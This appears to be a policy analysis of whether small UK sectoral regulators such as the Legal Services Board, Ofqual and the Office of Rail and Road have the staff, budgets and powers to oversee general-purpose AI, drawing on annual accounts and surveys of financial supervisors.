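# Can small sectoral regulators oversee general-purpose AI? Staff, budgets, powers and shared arrangements

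## What do small regulators have to do about general-purpose AI?

A sectoral regulator is a public body that oversees one field, such as legal services, school exams, railways or credit unions. The law sets its remit, meaning the activities and organisations it may oversee. Within that remit, it usually licenses and inspects organisations, publishes guidance on the rules, and penalises those that break them, with anything from a warning to a fine or the loss of a licence. The mix of powers varies considerably between regulators.

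British regulators have already applied these tools to AI, and *AI regulation in the UK*, an early 2026 survey by the law firm Bird & Bird, gives three examples. Ofgem, the energy regulator, published guidance in May 2025 on how the companies it licenses should govern their use of AI. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) treats most AI with a medical purpose as a medical device, which has to meet the device rules before it goes on sale. Ofcom, the communications regulator, fined the operator of an AI "nudification" site in November 2025 for failing to check users' ages. An investigator can establish that failure without knowing anything about the model behind the site, and much of regulators' work on AI similarly doesn't require computer scientists.

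A cross-economy regulator enforces one kind of law in every field. In Britain the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO, now the Information Commission) does this for data protection, and the Equality and Human Rights Commission (EHRC) does it for equality law. Sectoral and cross-economy regulators often oversee the same product. In *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2023), the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), then the ministry for AI policy, gave the fictional example of an insurer that designs an algorithm to set premiums. Data protection, equality and consumer law may all apply to the algorithm, as may the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000, the main statute of the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA). In another of the ministry's examples, a tool that shortlists job applicants concerns the ICO, the EHRC and the Employment Agency Standards Inspectorate,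 which polices recruitment agencies.

A regulator counts as small here if few of its staff could test a piece of AI software and understand the result. According to Bird & Bird, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) has a data and technology unit of 80 people, while some other regulators lack the resources and technical expertise to deal with AI in a meaningful way. Three examples of small regulators are the Legal Services Board, which oversees the bodies that regulate lawyers in England and Wales; Ofqual, which regulates exams and qualifications in England; and the Office of Rail and Road, which oversees safety and competition on the railways. The Office of Rail and Road counts as small even though it has plenty of engineers and inspectors.

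### From the model to the regulated firm

A general-purpose AI model, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, can do many different tasks, and companies can build it into many products. British official documents mostly call these foundation models. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, contrasts the most advanced of them with conventional tools, which perform one specific task. A program that only scores loan applicants falls within one field, and the financial regulator can learn how it works, but a general-purpose model doesn't belong to any single field.

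Suppose a firm of solicitors buys an AI research assistant. The first company in the supply chain is the model's provider, which trains and tests the model, sets the terms of use and sells access through an interface that other software can call. A legal-software company buys that access, writes standing instructions for the model, connects it to a database of case law and sells the result. This product is an AI system, and the software company is its provider. The law firm is the deployer because it uses the system in its own work, perhaps to draft advice. A client receives the advice and relies on a court judgment that the system made up.

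The sectoral regulator usually oversees the law firm that uses the AI. The Solicitors Regulation Authority authorised the firm, can ask how its solicitors check drafts, and can discipline them if they do not. The Legal Services Board supervises the Solicitors Regulation Authority, not the firm. Neither body licensed the software company or the model's provider, yet those companies hold the answers to some of the most important questions, such as whether the provider replaced the model with a newer version last month, or whether anyone tested the product on English rather than American law. The firm may not know, in which case an inspector who visits it will not find out either.

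Other companies can buy access to the same model. An exam board uses it to mark scripts (regulated by Ofqual), a train operator to summarise track inspection reports (the Office of Rail and Road), and an insurer to sort claims (the FCA). The provider has done nothing special for any of these fields. Adapting a finished model is far cheaper than training one, so products appear in every remit at about the same time. If the model has a weakness, such as a tendency to fill gaps with plausible inventions, it turns up as bad legal advice, a wrong grade and a missed track defect. Each regulator sees only the failure in its own field and may spend its own effort on finding the common cause. DSIT noted in 2023 that relatively few organisations develop such models, and that the models' opacity makes it hard to decide who should answer for what they produce. The small number of providers could make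 oversight easier if somebody were looking at them, but it makes little difference to a regulator whose remit ends at the law firm or the exam board.

Some regulators oversee other parts of the AI supply chain. The MHRA deals with the makers of medical products, a step before the hospitals that use them. The ICO can oversee the developers of the models themselves, because training a model often involves personal data. Bird & Bird report that the ICO's plan for 2025/26 includes securing assurances from foundation model developers about how they safeguard that data. A regulator's position in the chain depends much more on the law it enforces than on its size. But the small sectoral bodies mostly regulate people and organisations that provide a service, so they mostly deal with deployers of AI.

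Contracts can make this position worse. Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights concluded in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) that AI developers have far too much freedom to pass liability to deployers, who are often less powerful and badly placed to spot risks or prevent harm. If that is right, the party a regulator can reach is often the one least able to do anything about the fault. DSIT had considered the problem in 2023 but left the existing allocation of liability alone because it judged it too soon to settle the matter. It was concerned that too much liability for businesses using AI would discourage adoption, and that too much for developers of foundation models, which have many different uses, would hamper innovation.

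### Regulatory capacity

Regulatory capacity means the staff, money and legal powers a regulator has for its work. A regulator can have some of these and lack others. It may have the right to demand a technical file but nobody who can read it. It may employ two good data scientists but be unable to pay for the computing time and model access that a proper test requires. Or it may have the people and the budget, but powers over only the deployer. DSIT listed remit, powers and capabilities as possible barriers to the work it was asking regulators to do. It gave self-driving cars as an example of a remit that no longer fits, because the law had protected road users by licensing human drivers and these cars don't have one.

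In *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, a speech at Imperial College London, the British minister for AI, Kanishka Narayan (2026), discussed the laws Parliament passed to protect children in the mills during the Industrial Revolution. They achieved little because the state could not enforce them. The government created a factory inspectorate in 1833, with four inspectors for thousands of mills, which Narayan called a modest and insufficient beginning. The comparison fits small regulators fairly well, except that factory inspectors could enter the factories they oversaw, whereas the regulator of a law firm cannot enter the company that trained the model the firm uses.

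### How the job came to existing regulators

The United Kingdom chose this arrangement deliberately. In March 2023 the Conservative government set out a policy of regulating AI at the point of use, meaning that regulators would oversee how AI is used in each field, not the underlying models. It ruled out a new AI regulator and gave existing regulators five principles to apply within their remits: safety, transparency, fairness, accountability, and a route to contest decisions and get redress. The principles had no legal force, though ministers expected to add a duty to have regard to them if voluntary adoption fell short. DSIT asked regulators to work out how the principles applied in their fields, issue guidance on how to comply, and write joint guidance for businesses that answer to several of them.

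The case for the policy is that the risks of AI depend on how it is used. A chatbot that summarises a long article and a chatbot that gives medical advice may run on the same model, but their risks are very different. People who already know medicine, exams or railways are well placed to judge the risks in those fields. Ministers also feared that early legislation would burden businesses before anyone understood the technology. These are good reasons to give much of the work to the regulators who oversee how AI is used, but they do not show that those regulators can do all of it. DSIT acknowledged in the same paper that some regulators had limited capacity and little access to AI expertise, and warned that this could lead to inconsistent enforcement. It promised a central team in government that would, among other things, help smaller regulators understand AI risks. Some regulators also told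 DSIT that they lacked a legal basis for considering the principles at all.

By February 2024 the government had moved some way towards its critics. DSIT's *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2024), the government's formal response to the consultation, announced £10 million to build up regulators' AI capabilities. It also accepted that highly capable general-purpose systems were difficult to regulate through a context-based approach, and made a case for binding requirements on the few companies that develop them. Sectoral regulators would continue to set rules for use and oversee deployers, while somebody else oversaw providers.

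The second half of it is still missing. According to *From Turing to Tomorrow*, an analysis published by the Centre for the Governance of AI, the Labour government elected in 2024 promised to fill the gap but had not done so when the analysis was written. Meanwhile, the emphasis of the regulators' job changed. Bird & Bird read the Conservative policy as envisaging that regulators would use their enforcement powers, while Labour's AI Opportunities Action Plan encouraged them to promote AI in their sectors.

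The clearest statement of the new job is a letter of 28 January 2026. Kendall and Kyle (2026), in *How will regulators enable safe AI-powered innovation*, wrote as the secretaries of state for technology and for business. They asked each regulator to publish a plan by May 2026 for enabling safe AI innovation in its field. Suggested steps included:

- guidance on how existing rules apply, both to regulated firms that use AI and to new AI products and services;
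- approval processes that can cope with products that keep changing after approval;
- work on whether anonymised or synthetic data sets could be made available to AI developers;
- sandboxes, which are supervised settings for trying out new products, where uncertainty about the rules is holding firms back.

Each regulator must then report every year on what it did, with metrics, and on any changes needed to remove barriers to adoption.

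Nineteen regulators received a version of the letter. The UK government's *How will regulators support safe AI-powered innovation* (2026) lists the FCA, the CMA and the Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises banks, among the recipients, along with Ofqual, the Legal Services Board and the Office of Rail and Road. Ofcom and the EHRC are not on the list. Departments adapted the letter slightly for each recipient, but the basic request was the same whether or not a regulator had its own data science unit. The reply from the Bank of England and the Prudential Regulation Authority makes AI a supervisory priority for the year, according to A&O Shearman's *BoE and PRA Response On AI In Financial Services* (2026).

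The published template includes no funding. A day later, the technology ministry issued a progress report on its wider AI plan. MLex's *Regulatory aspects of national AI plan partially complete, UK govt says* (2026) mentions further funding in that report for regulators to improve their AI capabilities. So there was some money for regulators, but ministers did not attach it to the request.

Bird & Bird suggest that the way foundation models cut across sectors matters less if regulators are mainly there to promote AI. They have a point, since nothing on the ministers' list requires a regulator to test a system or find out which models its sector depends on. But the item about approvals is hard to carry out without technical staff. A regulator that approves a product and lets it change afterwards needs someone who can tell a routine update from a replacement of the underlying model. Regulators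 also need to know which products are safe in order to promote safe adoption.

Computer Weekly's *Lack of resources greatest hurdle for regulating AI, MPs told* reported that at least 13 British regulators had remits relating to AI and none was dedicated to it. In September 2026, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights found that no single body co-ordinates their work, and called for an AI Bill and a new regulator. The government's reply of 20 November stressed the continuing role of the existing specialist regulators. According to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026), the prime minister, Andy Burnham, told MPs that agreement on common international principles should come before a domestic AI law. There is no timetable for such a law, and the sectoral bodies remain responsible for now.

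In the European Union, the AI Act requires national market surveillance authorities to check AI systems on the market, while the AI Office, part of the European Commission, enforces the rules on general-purpose models. In the United States, federal agencies such as the National Credit Union Administration mostly apply older sector laws to the AI used by the firms they regulate.

Governments and regulators can try to remedy weak capacity in several ways. Regulators can join a coordination forum, a standing group in which each keeps its own powers. In Britain, the CMA, FCA, ICO and Ofcom belong to the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum, which published their joint letter to ministers on personal AI agents in November (DRCF 2026). Regulators can also set up a shared-expertise arrangement, in which several of them draw on a common pool of specialists, testing facilities or money. They can use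 AI tools in their own work, or rely on private auditors to examine the systems they cannot examine themselves. Legislators can name a lead regulator, with first or sole responsibility for a matter that falls within several remits, or create a single AI regulator with enforcement powers. Alex Sobel, chair of the Joint Committee on Human Rights, urged the creation of a single regulator in the committee's *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026).

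## How many technical staff do small regulators have, and what can they afford?

Ofcom employs about 60 specialists in AI and machine learning, while the Legal Services Board has the equivalent of 44 full-time staff in total. A small regulator doesn't need to match Ofcom, but it may need a few people who can examine an AI product and argue with the company that sells it. Whether it can get them depends partly on what they cost, and at least as much on who has to approve the regulator's spending.

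### Counting the specialists

The Ofcom figure comes from Andrew Breeze, the regulator's director for online safety technology policy. He told a hearing of the Joint Committee on Human Rights on 4 February 2026 that Ofcom had around 100 technology experts and around 60 AI and machine learning experts. *Ofcom’s Strategic Approach to AI, 2025/26*, wired-gov's June 2025 summary of Ofcom's plans, lists more than 100 technology experts, 60 of whom focused on AI. The two groups therefore overlap, and the total is nearer 100 than 160. It barely changed between the two dates. Ofcom's *Annual Report and Accounts 2025/26* gives a total workforce of 1,682 full-time equivalent staff, of whom the AI specialists make up about 3.6%.

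Sixty specialists is a smaller number than it sounds, because Ofcom regulates telecoms, broadcasting, post, the radio spectrum and online safety. Breeze called the pace of change Ofcom's biggest challenge, but one it has the resources to meet. In its AI strategy for 2026/27, Ofcom (2026) describes an in-house laboratory where staff test online safety tools. Its experts have also tested common watermarking schemes, which embed a mark in an image to show where it came from, and measured how far someone could remove the marks. Ofcom used its research on deepfakes when drafting a code of practice on fraudulent advertising. A regulator without such staff would have had to rely on the watermark designers' claims or pay someone else to run the tests.

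Small regulators publish much less about their technical staff. The staff tables in the Legal Services Board's *Annual report and accounts 2025-2026* (2026) and Ofqual's *Annual Report and Accounts 2025 to 2026* (2026) sort people by type of contract, pay and sex, but not by skill.

| Regulator | Budget, 2025/26 | Staff (full-time equivalent) | AI specialists | Staff turnover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
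| Legal Services Board | £5.7 million | 44.1 | No separate count in staff tables | 15% |
| Ofqual | £32.4 million | 347.8 | No separate count in staff tables | 12% |
| Ofcom | £226.8 million | 1,682 | About 60 | 7.6% |

Ofqual has staff who work with data. It has an executive director for research and analysis, publishes official statistics on qualifications and their prices, and runs interactive tools for exploring its data. In the Office of Rail and Road's *Annual report and accounts 2025-2026* (2026), its interim chief executive, Feras Alshaker, describes an in-house AI tool that helps staff analyse complex data, so someone there presumably knows how such tools fail. Exam statisticians and railway analysts could probably learn to evaluate an AI system faster than most of their colleagues, but they already have jobs, and testing a language model takes different skills from analysing exam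 results.

The Legal Services Board has less existing technical capacity. An outside company manages its IT, and it used two specialist contractors during the year. Its chair, Monisha Shah, reports that it has started to strengthen its data and technology capability and has used savings, including some from an office move, to build capability.

If these bodies employed AI specialists in the same proportion as Ofcom, Ofqual would have about 12 and the Legal Services Board between one and two. Ofqual would then have a respectable team, but one or two specialists would struggle however seriously the Legal Services Board took AI.

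### The smallest useful team

Examining an AI product takes as much work for a small regulator as for a large one. To find out whether a research assistant built on a general-purpose model is reliable, a legal regulator would need people to design a test, judge whether the results are meaningful, and write software that runs the test many times, since a model can answer the same question differently on each attempt. It would also need a lawyer who can spot a bad answer, whom it already has, and someone who can read the supplier's technical documents and press for the missing ones. The team must also be large enough to cover holidays and resignations. Five specialists is a reasonable guess at the smallest team that could do this routinely, though three good people could do a lot.

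Turnover makes very small teams fragile. At the Legal Services Board's turnover rate of 15% a year, a regulator with a single specialist has a 15% chance each year of losing all its specialist expertise. A team of five has a 56% chance of losing at least one member in a year but almost no chance of losing all five, assuming that people leave independently of one another. Ofcom, at its own turnover rate, would lose four or five of its 60 AI specialists in a typical year, and the rest could carry on.

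If the full cost of each specialist is £100,000 a year, including the employer's national insurance and pension contributions, five cost £500,000 a year. That is 10% of a £5 million budget, 2.9% of a £17.1 million budget and 0.25% of a £200 million budget. The next table applies the same calculation to the budgets of actual regulators, at £100,000 and £200,000 per specialist. The figure for the Office of Rail and Road is its operating income for 2024-25, from its *Annual report and accounts 2024-2025*. The others are budgets for 2025/26.

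| Regulator | Annual budget or income | Five specialists at £100,000 each | Five specialists at £200,000 each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal Services Board | £5.7 million | 8.7% | 17.5% |
| EHRC | £17.1 million | 2.9% | 5.8% |
| Ofqual | £32.4 million | 1.5% | 3.1% |
| Office of Rail and Road | £40.8 million | 1.2% | 2.4% |
| Ofcom | £226.8 million | 0.2% | 0.4% |

Ofqual and the Office of Rail and Road would find it difficult but feasible to fund a small technical team from their tight budgets. For the Legal Services Board, such a team would be one of its largest activities.

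### What £100,000 buys

A full cost of £100,000 would cover a salary of roughly £76,000 at the Legal Services Board and £71,000 at Ofqual, because the employer also pays national insurance, pension contributions and other costs. In 2025/26 these came to about £32 for every £100 of permanent staff wages at the Legal Services Board and about £42 at Ofqual. Most of the difference is pensions. Ofqual's staff can join the civil service scheme, into which Ofqual pays about 29% of pensionable pay, while the Legal Services Board's staff are public servants outside that scheme and get up to 13%.

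Either salary would put the new hire high on the pay scale. The median employee at the Legal Services Board received about £66,000 in 2025/26, and a quarter of staff received more than about £78,000. At Ofqual the median salary was about £46,000, and three-quarters of staff earned less than £59,000. Ofqual would have to pay an AI specialist more than most of its career exam staff, which managers could justify but would find awkward.

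Banks, consultancies and AI companies recruit from the same pool of people as regulators, and government pay guidance does not bind them. If competition pushed the full cost of a specialist to £200,000, the salary at the Legal Services Board would be about £151,000, just below the £155,000 to £160,000 it pays its chief executive. Salaries at the Gambling Commission ranged from £26,000 to £194,000 in 2024-25, according to its *Annual report and accounts 2024 to 2025*. How much a regulator must pay depends a lot on whom it wants. Small regulators mostly need analysts who can run existing tests and read the results, and these analysts cost less than researchers who can invent new tests.

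Public bodies can offer things other than money. Ofcom recruits technical experts by promising hands-on work with new technology on regulatory problems, alongside lawyers and policy staff, and a career in a public-interest organisation. It also offers a bonus scheme and private medical insurance. Its low turnover suggests that this works reasonably well, although the figure covers all staff and specialists may leave at a different rate. A small regulator can make the same appeal to public service, but it can't offer a laboratory, dozens of colleagues doing similar work, or an obvious next job within the organisation.

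Testing also needs computing time and paid access to models, but small regulators spend most of their money on people. Staff account for 81% of Ofqual's spending and 77% of the Office of Rail and Road's operating costs. The Legal Services Board's costs other than staff, board and panel members came to about £1.3 million in 2025/26, which had to cover the office, IT, research and outside lawyers. Even a testing budget of £100,000 a year would equal about 8% of that amount.

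A new AI team would also compete with existing work for staff. The Legal Services Board spent part of 2025/26 taking enforcement action against the Solicitors Regulation Authority over its regulation of two law firms, Axiom Ince and SSB Group, and reviewing the guidance that legal regulators give on who may conduct litigation. Pressures like these pushed some planned projects into the following year. A team of five would equal 11% of the Board's workforce, and moving that many people to AI would be hard to justify to the clients harmed in the Axiom Ince and SSB cases.

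Arguably the Legal Services Board shouldn't build such a team, since it doesn't deal with law firms directly. One or two people who understood AI well enough to ask the Solicitors Regulation Authority hard questions might be enough, and at £100,000 each they would cost 1.7% to 3.5% of the budget. This is probably the right approach for the very smallest bodies, but most of the testing would then have to happen elsewhere, and the regulator would again depend on one or two people staying in their jobs.

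### Who controls the money

Lawyers fund the Legal Services Board indirectly. The Board charges a levy to the bodies that regulate them, and those bodies recover the cost through the fees they charge the profession. In 2025/26 the levy averaged £27.88 per authorised person, which implies about 203,000 people. A £500,000 AI team would add about £2.46 each, leaving the levy below its 2009/10 peak of over £34, even before allowing for inflation. On these numbers the legal profession could easily afford an AI team for its oversight regulator.

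The Legal Services Board is funded by a levy on the profession, but the Lord Chancellor, the minister in charge of the Ministry of Justice, has to agree its budget. Its 3.25% pay award followed guidance from the Cabinet Office, the department that sets limits on public-sector pay rises, even though no taxpayer was paying for it. The regulator also cannot build up savings, because any money left at the end of the year goes back to the profession through a lower levy, according to its *Finance Report* (2026) for January. During 2025/26 it put £200,000 of an expected underspend into a set of projects, but money like that suits a one-off study much better than a permanent post.

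Still, the Legal Services Board's average staff rose from 38.4 to 44.1 in a single year, an increase slightly larger than the five-person team in the illustration, and its budget went up by 8.5%. So a small levy-funded body can add people when the minister agrees. The budget it submitted for 2026/27 looks tighter. At £5.87 million, it was about £150,000 more than the year before, and a pay rise would use up much of that increase.

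Parliament funds Ofqual, under limits agreed with the Treasury. Ofqual collected £2.5 million in fines in 2025-26, enough to pay for the illustrative team five times over, but had to hand all of it to the Treasury. The rule is sensible, since a regulator shouldn't depend on fines to pay its staff. Ofqual's planned day-to-day spending falls slightly in cash terms, from £30.9 million in 2025-26 to £30.2 million in 2028-29. Its average salary rose by 6.4% in the latest year, and its workforce shrank by the equivalent of 14 full-time staff. If pay keeps rising while the budget doesn't, each AI specialist Ofqual hires will have to replace at least one other employee, and probably more.

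Ofqual also spent £1.17 million less than its budget in 2025-26, more than twice the cost of the team. That weakens any claim that it had no money to spare. But part of the underspend was money set aside for litigation and the Covid-19 inquiry, and one year's savings can't fund permanent jobs. Neither can one-off government grants for regulators' AI skills, such as the £10 million that ministers announced in 2024.

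The EHRC, which is small but covers the whole economy, shows how far the real value of government funding can fall. Its chair, Mary-Ann Stephenson, told the Joint Committee on Human Rights that the government set its budget at £17.1 million in 2012, as the minimum it then needed to perform its legal functions, and had frozen it there ever since. She expected a small cost-of-living increase in the coming financial year. She called the freeze a 35% cut over ten years, which doesn't quite match the 2012 start date, but a loss of that size is plausible given how much prices have risen. Reversing a 35% cut would take a budget of about £26.3 million. The commission has also taken on extra work during the freeze, including gender pay gap reporting.

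The EHRC judged that doing more on the government's AI principles would take "a significant reallocation of our resources", as Smulian reported in *Equalities watchdog expresses concern at its limited ability to respond to risks*. It decided not to write dedicated guidance on them for the rest of its strategic plan. For 2024-25 it concentrated on digital exclusion, with some work on AI in recruitment and police use of facial recognition.

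Ofqual started with a budget close to the EHRC's. In a letter to the MP Neil O'Brien, Ofqual (2025) gave its budget for day-to-day spending in 2012-13 as £18.1 million. By 2025-26 it was spending £30.9 million, an increase of 71% in cash, while the EHRC's budget hadn't changed. Both depend on government money, so the type of funding cannot explain the difference, and ministers and Parliament chose to spend more on exams regulation than on equality law.

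Fees from industry give a regulator a little more room to spend, but only for a while. The Gambling Commission is funded by licence fees that the government last reviewed in 2021. Since then, it has spent more on fighting illegal gambling, on reforms and on its data capabilities, while inflation has raised its other costs. *Proposed changes to Gambling Commission fees*, a government consultation, reports that the Commission drew £3.1 million from its reserves in 2024-25 and expected to draw another £5 million in 2025-26, which would leave it close to its minimum reserve of £4 million. The Commission could therefore invest in data skills before its income caught up, which Ofqual and the Legal Services Board could hardly do, but it then ran short of reserves and needed the government to raise its fees.

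The Office of Rail and Road also earns nearly all its income from charges, yet its civil service pay strategy follows Cabinet Office limits, according to its *Remuneration and staff report*. Its income hardly changed between 2023-24 and 2024-25, while staff costs rose by £0.7 million and it cut other administrative spending by about the same amount. The government has since asked it to oversee the Lower Thames Crossing, a large road project, and Transport for London's capital programme. It also expects to oversee Great British Railways, the new body due to start work in autumn 2027, and is running a transformation programme to prepare. Its managers will have to divide their attention between AI expertise and railway reform.

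Ofcom also works under a spending cap, but its staff has nearly doubled since 2017/18, when it had the equivalent of 893 full-time employees. The nearly 800 it has added are more than twice Ofqual's entire workforce. The £22.3 million increase in its 2025/26 budget is almost four times the Legal Services Board's total budget. The government raised the cap so that Ofcom could prepare for new duties, and most of the extra money came from radio spectrum licence payments that Ofcom was allowed to keep.

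Other large regulators take over work and staff from smaller ones. The Financial Conduct Authority's *Annual report and accounts 2025/26* (2026) describes preparations to absorb the Payment Systems Regulator and to supervise professional services firms' compliance with money-laundering rules.

Ofcom grew because of new laws, above all the Online Safety Act, which gave it specific duties and a way to fund them. New duties don't always bring money, as the EHRC found with pay gap reporting. But a regulator has a much stronger case for a bigger budget when Parliament has given it a duty than when it has only a letter from ministers. The January 2026 letter asked Ofqual, the Legal Services Board and the Office of Rail and Road for plans to support AI, but gave them no new duties and no money to hire staff.

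## What do regulators themselves say they lack?

Regulators asked by researchers or ministers what holds them back on AI usually cite a lack of skills, money, and information about what firms are doing. Many of the surveys behind these answers mix questions about a regulator's own use of AI, for instance to sort complaints, with questions about its ability to oversee the AI that firms use. A regulator can do well at one and badly at the other. Everyone at Ofqual could have a chatbot, for example, and they still might not know whether an exam board's marking software treated some students unfairly.

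The Alan Turing Institute's *Common Regulatory Capacity for AI* (2022), commissioned by the government's Office for AI, distinguished regulators' own use of AI ("AI for Regulation") from their oversight of it ("Regulation of AI"). Researchers at the Institute, the UK's national centre for data science and AI, interviewed staff at regulators of different sizes and in different fields. They found gaps in both areas at the level of the system (roughly, how well regulators work as a group), the organisation and the people taking part. Regulators lacked knowledge, skills and resources and coordinated too little with one another, and their leaders had trouble managing the change. Interviewees also described difficulty in attracting and keeping talented staff. Some of what they wanted was basic, such as a shared vocabulary for AI and a map of where firms in each remit were using it.

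The Institute described these obstacles as common to all regulators, but the same obstacle can do more damage to a very small team. The Institute discussed size when it proposed a shared hub as a remedy, which would have to meet the different needs of larger and smaller regulators. The interviews predate ChatGPT, so general-purpose AI did not create these shortages, though it has probably made them matter more.

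### Two surveys of financial supervisors

The best recent numbers come from two surveys of the financial sector by groups at the University of Cambridge. The Cambridge SupTech Lab studies "suptech" (supervisory technology), the software supervisors use in their own work. Its *State of SupTech Report 2025* covered 148 financial supervisors. For *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report*, the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance surveyed 628 organisations online between October 2025 and January 2026: 130 central banks and other regulators, 352 financial firms and 146 companies that sell AI to the industry.

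| What regulators reported | Survey | Which ability it concerns |
|---|---|---|
| 56% have limited capacity to supervise technology-driven innovation | State of SupTech Report 2025 | Overseeing firms |
| 54% have insufficient capability to assess AI tools | State of SupTech Report 2025 | Probably overseeing firms |
| 48% lack AI training, 47% talent, 45% technology and infrastructure | Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance | Using AI themselves |
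| 20% have reached an advanced stage of AI adoption | Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance | Using AI themselves |
| 24% collect data on firms' adoption of AI | Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance | Overseeing firms |
| 79% want regulators to invest in supervisory tools, skills and test environments | Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance | Both |

The 56% is about oversight, although technology-driven innovation includes crypto-assets and payment apps as well as AI. The 54% could be about oversight or purchasing, since a supervisor might need to assess an AI tool because a bank uses it or because a vendor is trying to sell it to the supervisor. Still, a supervisor who cannot judge a tool as a buyer is unlikely to do much better as an inspector.

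The headlines about regulators trailing banks concern regulators' own use of AI. Of the 130 regulators, 48% had not got past exploring AI and another third were running pilots, while 40% of the financial firms had already reached an advanced stage. This gap is weak evidence that regulators lack capacity. FStech's *Regulators lag behind FSIs in AI adoption, report finds* reports that the researchers partly attribute it to firms competing and wanting commercial value quickly, while regulators tolerate less risk and face different procurement constraints. About a quarter of the regulators used no foundation models and 46% used no cloud computing, which may simply reflect care to keep confidential bank records away from outside companies.

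Almost half of regulators named training as a barrier to adoption, but only 17% of firms put it among their top six problems. According to the World Economic Forum's *How better data practices are shaping the next phase of financial supervision* (2026), 38% of authorities in the SupTech Lab's survey saw weak data governance as a material barrier. These answers describe what stops regulators from running their own software.

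A third of regulators in advanced economies had reached the advanced stages of AI adoption, against 10% in emerging and developing ones. The Cambridge researchers suggest that tighter budgets, limited capacity and scarcer AI talent explain much of the gap. Starling Insights' *Closing the Gap in AI-Powered SupTech* (2026) cites SupTech Lab figures that show a similar gap for all supervisory technology, not just AI, with 85% of authorities using it in advanced economies and 53% elsewhere. Poorer countries are catching up, though, as the share of their authorities piloting AI tools or using them on a limited basis rose from 17% in 2024 to 30%.

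According to The Star's *Global regulators trail banks in AI as Mythos raises oversight concerns* (2026), the Cambridge report argues that regulators must adopt agentic AI, meaning systems that can act without human oversight, to match the systems they supervise. The argument has some merit, because people who use these tools every day learn how they go wrong. The Turing Institute's interviewees also wanted regulators to develop their ability to use AI alongside their ability to oversee it. But cloud accounts and tidy data, which would remove some of the barriers in the surveys, would not get a supervisor a technical file from the company that trained a bank's model.

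### What supervisors know about firms' AI

The Cambridge researchers also asked regulators what data they collect about AI in the firms they oversee. Regulators could answer that they collect it now, that they plan to within two years, or that they have no plans. On the basic matter of which firms have adopted AI and how, 24% collect data now and 43% have no plans to. The numbers fall as the questions get harder:

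- 18% collect data on firms' dependence on outside AI suppliers;
- 16% on model risk, data quality and governance;
- 13% on AI-related cyber risks;
- 9% on fraud and disinformation that involve AI;
- 5% on discrimination or bias, and 5% on market movements that AI systems might cause by acting alike.

This is better evidence about oversight than a general complaint about skills, because it concerns what regulators actually do, and officials have little to gain from admitting that nobody collects the data. Half of the regulators put algorithmic bias among the top five risks of AI in finance, but only six of the 114 that answered the question on bias collect any data about it, and 59% have no plans to. Similarly, 43% worry about dependence on critical outside suppliers, more than twice the share that collect data on it. In the same survey, 76% of firms used OpenAI's models. A supervisor with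 no record of which banks rely on which model couldn't say how far a fault in one model would spread.

The survey figures don't show why so few regulators collect this information. Some may lack the analysts to analyse it, and others the right to demand it. Inter-American Development Bank staff, writing about Latin America in the same report, note that a supervisor needs a legal mandate to request anything beyond the traditional accounts. Many firms would also have nothing to send. Of the 263 firms that answered a question about whether they monitor their AI for bias or discrimination, 65% said they did not.

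Regulators are asking for more investment in supervisors' skills and tools and would benefit from it, but 44% of the firms and 47% of the AI vendors also chose it as a priority for oversight. The firms' answers lend the regulators' claim some support, because firms have no obvious reason to exaggerate their supervisor's weakness and some might even prefer a weak supervisor. More firms (69%) wanted clearer guidance.

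All of these answers are self-reported, and participation in the Cambridge survey was voluntary. The researchers warn that organisations more engaged with AI may have been more likely to respond. If this is true of regulators, their actual rates of adoption and data collection are probably even lower than reported.

In these samples, difficulties among financial supervisors don't necessarily mean that other regulators are worse off, even though financial regulators are comparatively rich. In the Cambridge survey, 79 of the 130 regulators came from emerging and developing economies, and only two operated in North America. A central bank in a poor country may have less to spend on specialists than Ofqual does. Financial supervisors also have more to examine, because banks and insurers were building statistical models long before ChatGPT, so a shortage relative to that workload doesn't directly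 imply a similar one at a railway regulator. The inference is stronger within one country, such as Britain, where the Financial Conduct Authority and the Bank of England can afford things that the Legal Services Board can't, and any difficulty they report is likely to be worse for the Board.

### The plans of 2026

Neither survey covers exams, railways or legal services. For those fields, the closest equivalent is the set of plans that ministers requested in January 2026. The letter from Kendall and Kyle did not ask regulators what staff or money they needed, so any regulator that raised the subject did so unprompted.

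The Legal Services Board lists limited funding, a lack of specialist expertise and poor coordination among regulators in different sectors as current constraints in its AI plan for 2026-27, published in June, according to the Law Gazette. The Board wants the government's AI Action Plan for Justice to include "building regulatory capability" and to commit to "sustained, multi-year support for regulatory experimentation". Dino (2026), in *UK Legal Services Board unveils AI plan for 2026-27*, reports that longer-term funding would help regulators invest in sandboxes, standards testing and joint work with other regulators. The request for multi-year funding makes sense because the Board cannot build up savings.

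A regulator that wants money has an obvious reason to say it is short of money, but the staff and budget figures in the Board's accounts support its claim. The three constraints also closely match those the Turing Institute heard about four years earlier, when no particular grant was at stake. The Board also asked for help with sandboxes, which ministers had themselves suggested. The accounts do not show how much money the Board needs, or whether the money would do more good there than at the Solicitors Regulation Authority, which deals with law firms directly.

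The Board also lacks standards for judging AI legal tools, and money alone won't buy them quickly. The Legal Services Board's *AI tools show real promise to increase access to legal services* summarises a review that found almost no standards written for AI legal tools that consumers use directly. Of the standards the reviewers did find, 58% were guidance with no means of enforcement. In a separate survey of 1,000 adults in England and Wales, a minimum guarantee of accuracy was among the five protections people refused to trade away. Somebody would have to decide what level of accuracy is enough, for which legal problems, and then measure it. Without a standard, a test team could report that a chatbot answered 83 out of 100 questions correctly, but not whether that was a pass. The Board also told ministers that little research follows consumers over time as they move between chatbots, advice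 providers and lawyers, and it would like the Ministry of Justice to help fill the gap.

Larger regulators could answer ministers by pointing to work already under way. The ICO (2026) reported progress on its June 2025 AI and biometrics strategy and set out plans for the next 12 months. Writing for the Bank of England, deputy governors Breeden and Woods (2026) said that safe AI innovation had been an area of focus for several years.

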